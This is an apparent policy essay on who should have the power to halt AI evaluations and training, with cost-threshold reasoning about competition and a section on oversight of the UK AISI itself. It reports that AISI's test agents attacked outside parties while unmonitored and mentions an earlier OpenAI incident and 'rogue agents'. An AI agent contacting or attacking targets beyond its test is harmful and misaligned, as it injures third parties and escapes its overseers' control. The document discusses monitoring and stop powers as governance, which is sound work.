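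Applying fixed triggers takes less expertise, because a generalist can see that an agent has contacted an address outside its test. Deciding whether work can safely restart takes someone who understands the model. An evaluator with few such people should begin with a small number of powers it can use well.

Developers also worry about rivals that don't stop. Suppose a halt costs a developer $2 million directly and $8 million in sales lost to competitors. If the developer bears only $20 million of the possible harm, its threshold for stopping rises from 10% to 50%. For society, the lost sales are mostly a transfer from one company to another, so the right threshold stays close to 2%. Competition therefore strengthens the case for giving the decision to an outsider, unless the rival that gains is much more careless.

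That exception matters for long stops to training, which could hand the lead to a less careful developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the powers over training and release take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed up, much as some treaties do. This protects the first laboratories to sign, but the agreement may never take effect, and foreign developers may not join. A one-day halt to a single evaluation need not wait for such an agreement.

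### Who could stop the evaluator?

AISI's July test complicates the case for giving evaluators more power, because AISI's own agents attacked outsiders while nobody was monitoring them. Martin notes that the test took place the week after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. He praises AISI for promising that all future tests will have live monitoring and a way to switch the agents off. In November AISI was still extending its monitoring.

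An evaluator should accept the same triggers, logs and drills that it imposes on developers, and another body should have the power to stop it. Britain would have to write that power explicitly into law. HSE's prohibition notices don't bind Crown bodies, and AISI is part of a government ministry. HSE can send a government body a "Crown notice", but it is not legally binding. If Parliament copied the existing law, AISI might be able to stop OpenAI's tests, but nobody outside AISI could order it to stop its own.

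The new National Agentic Security Unit could hold the power to stop AISI's work, since its job is to respond to incidents with rogue agents. Both belong to the same government, so the unit's stop orders and any overrides should be public. In July, though, AISI ended its test within an hour of the alert without anyone ordering it to. An outsider reading its logs on the Saturday when the attacks began would have helped AISI more than someone with the power to stop the test.
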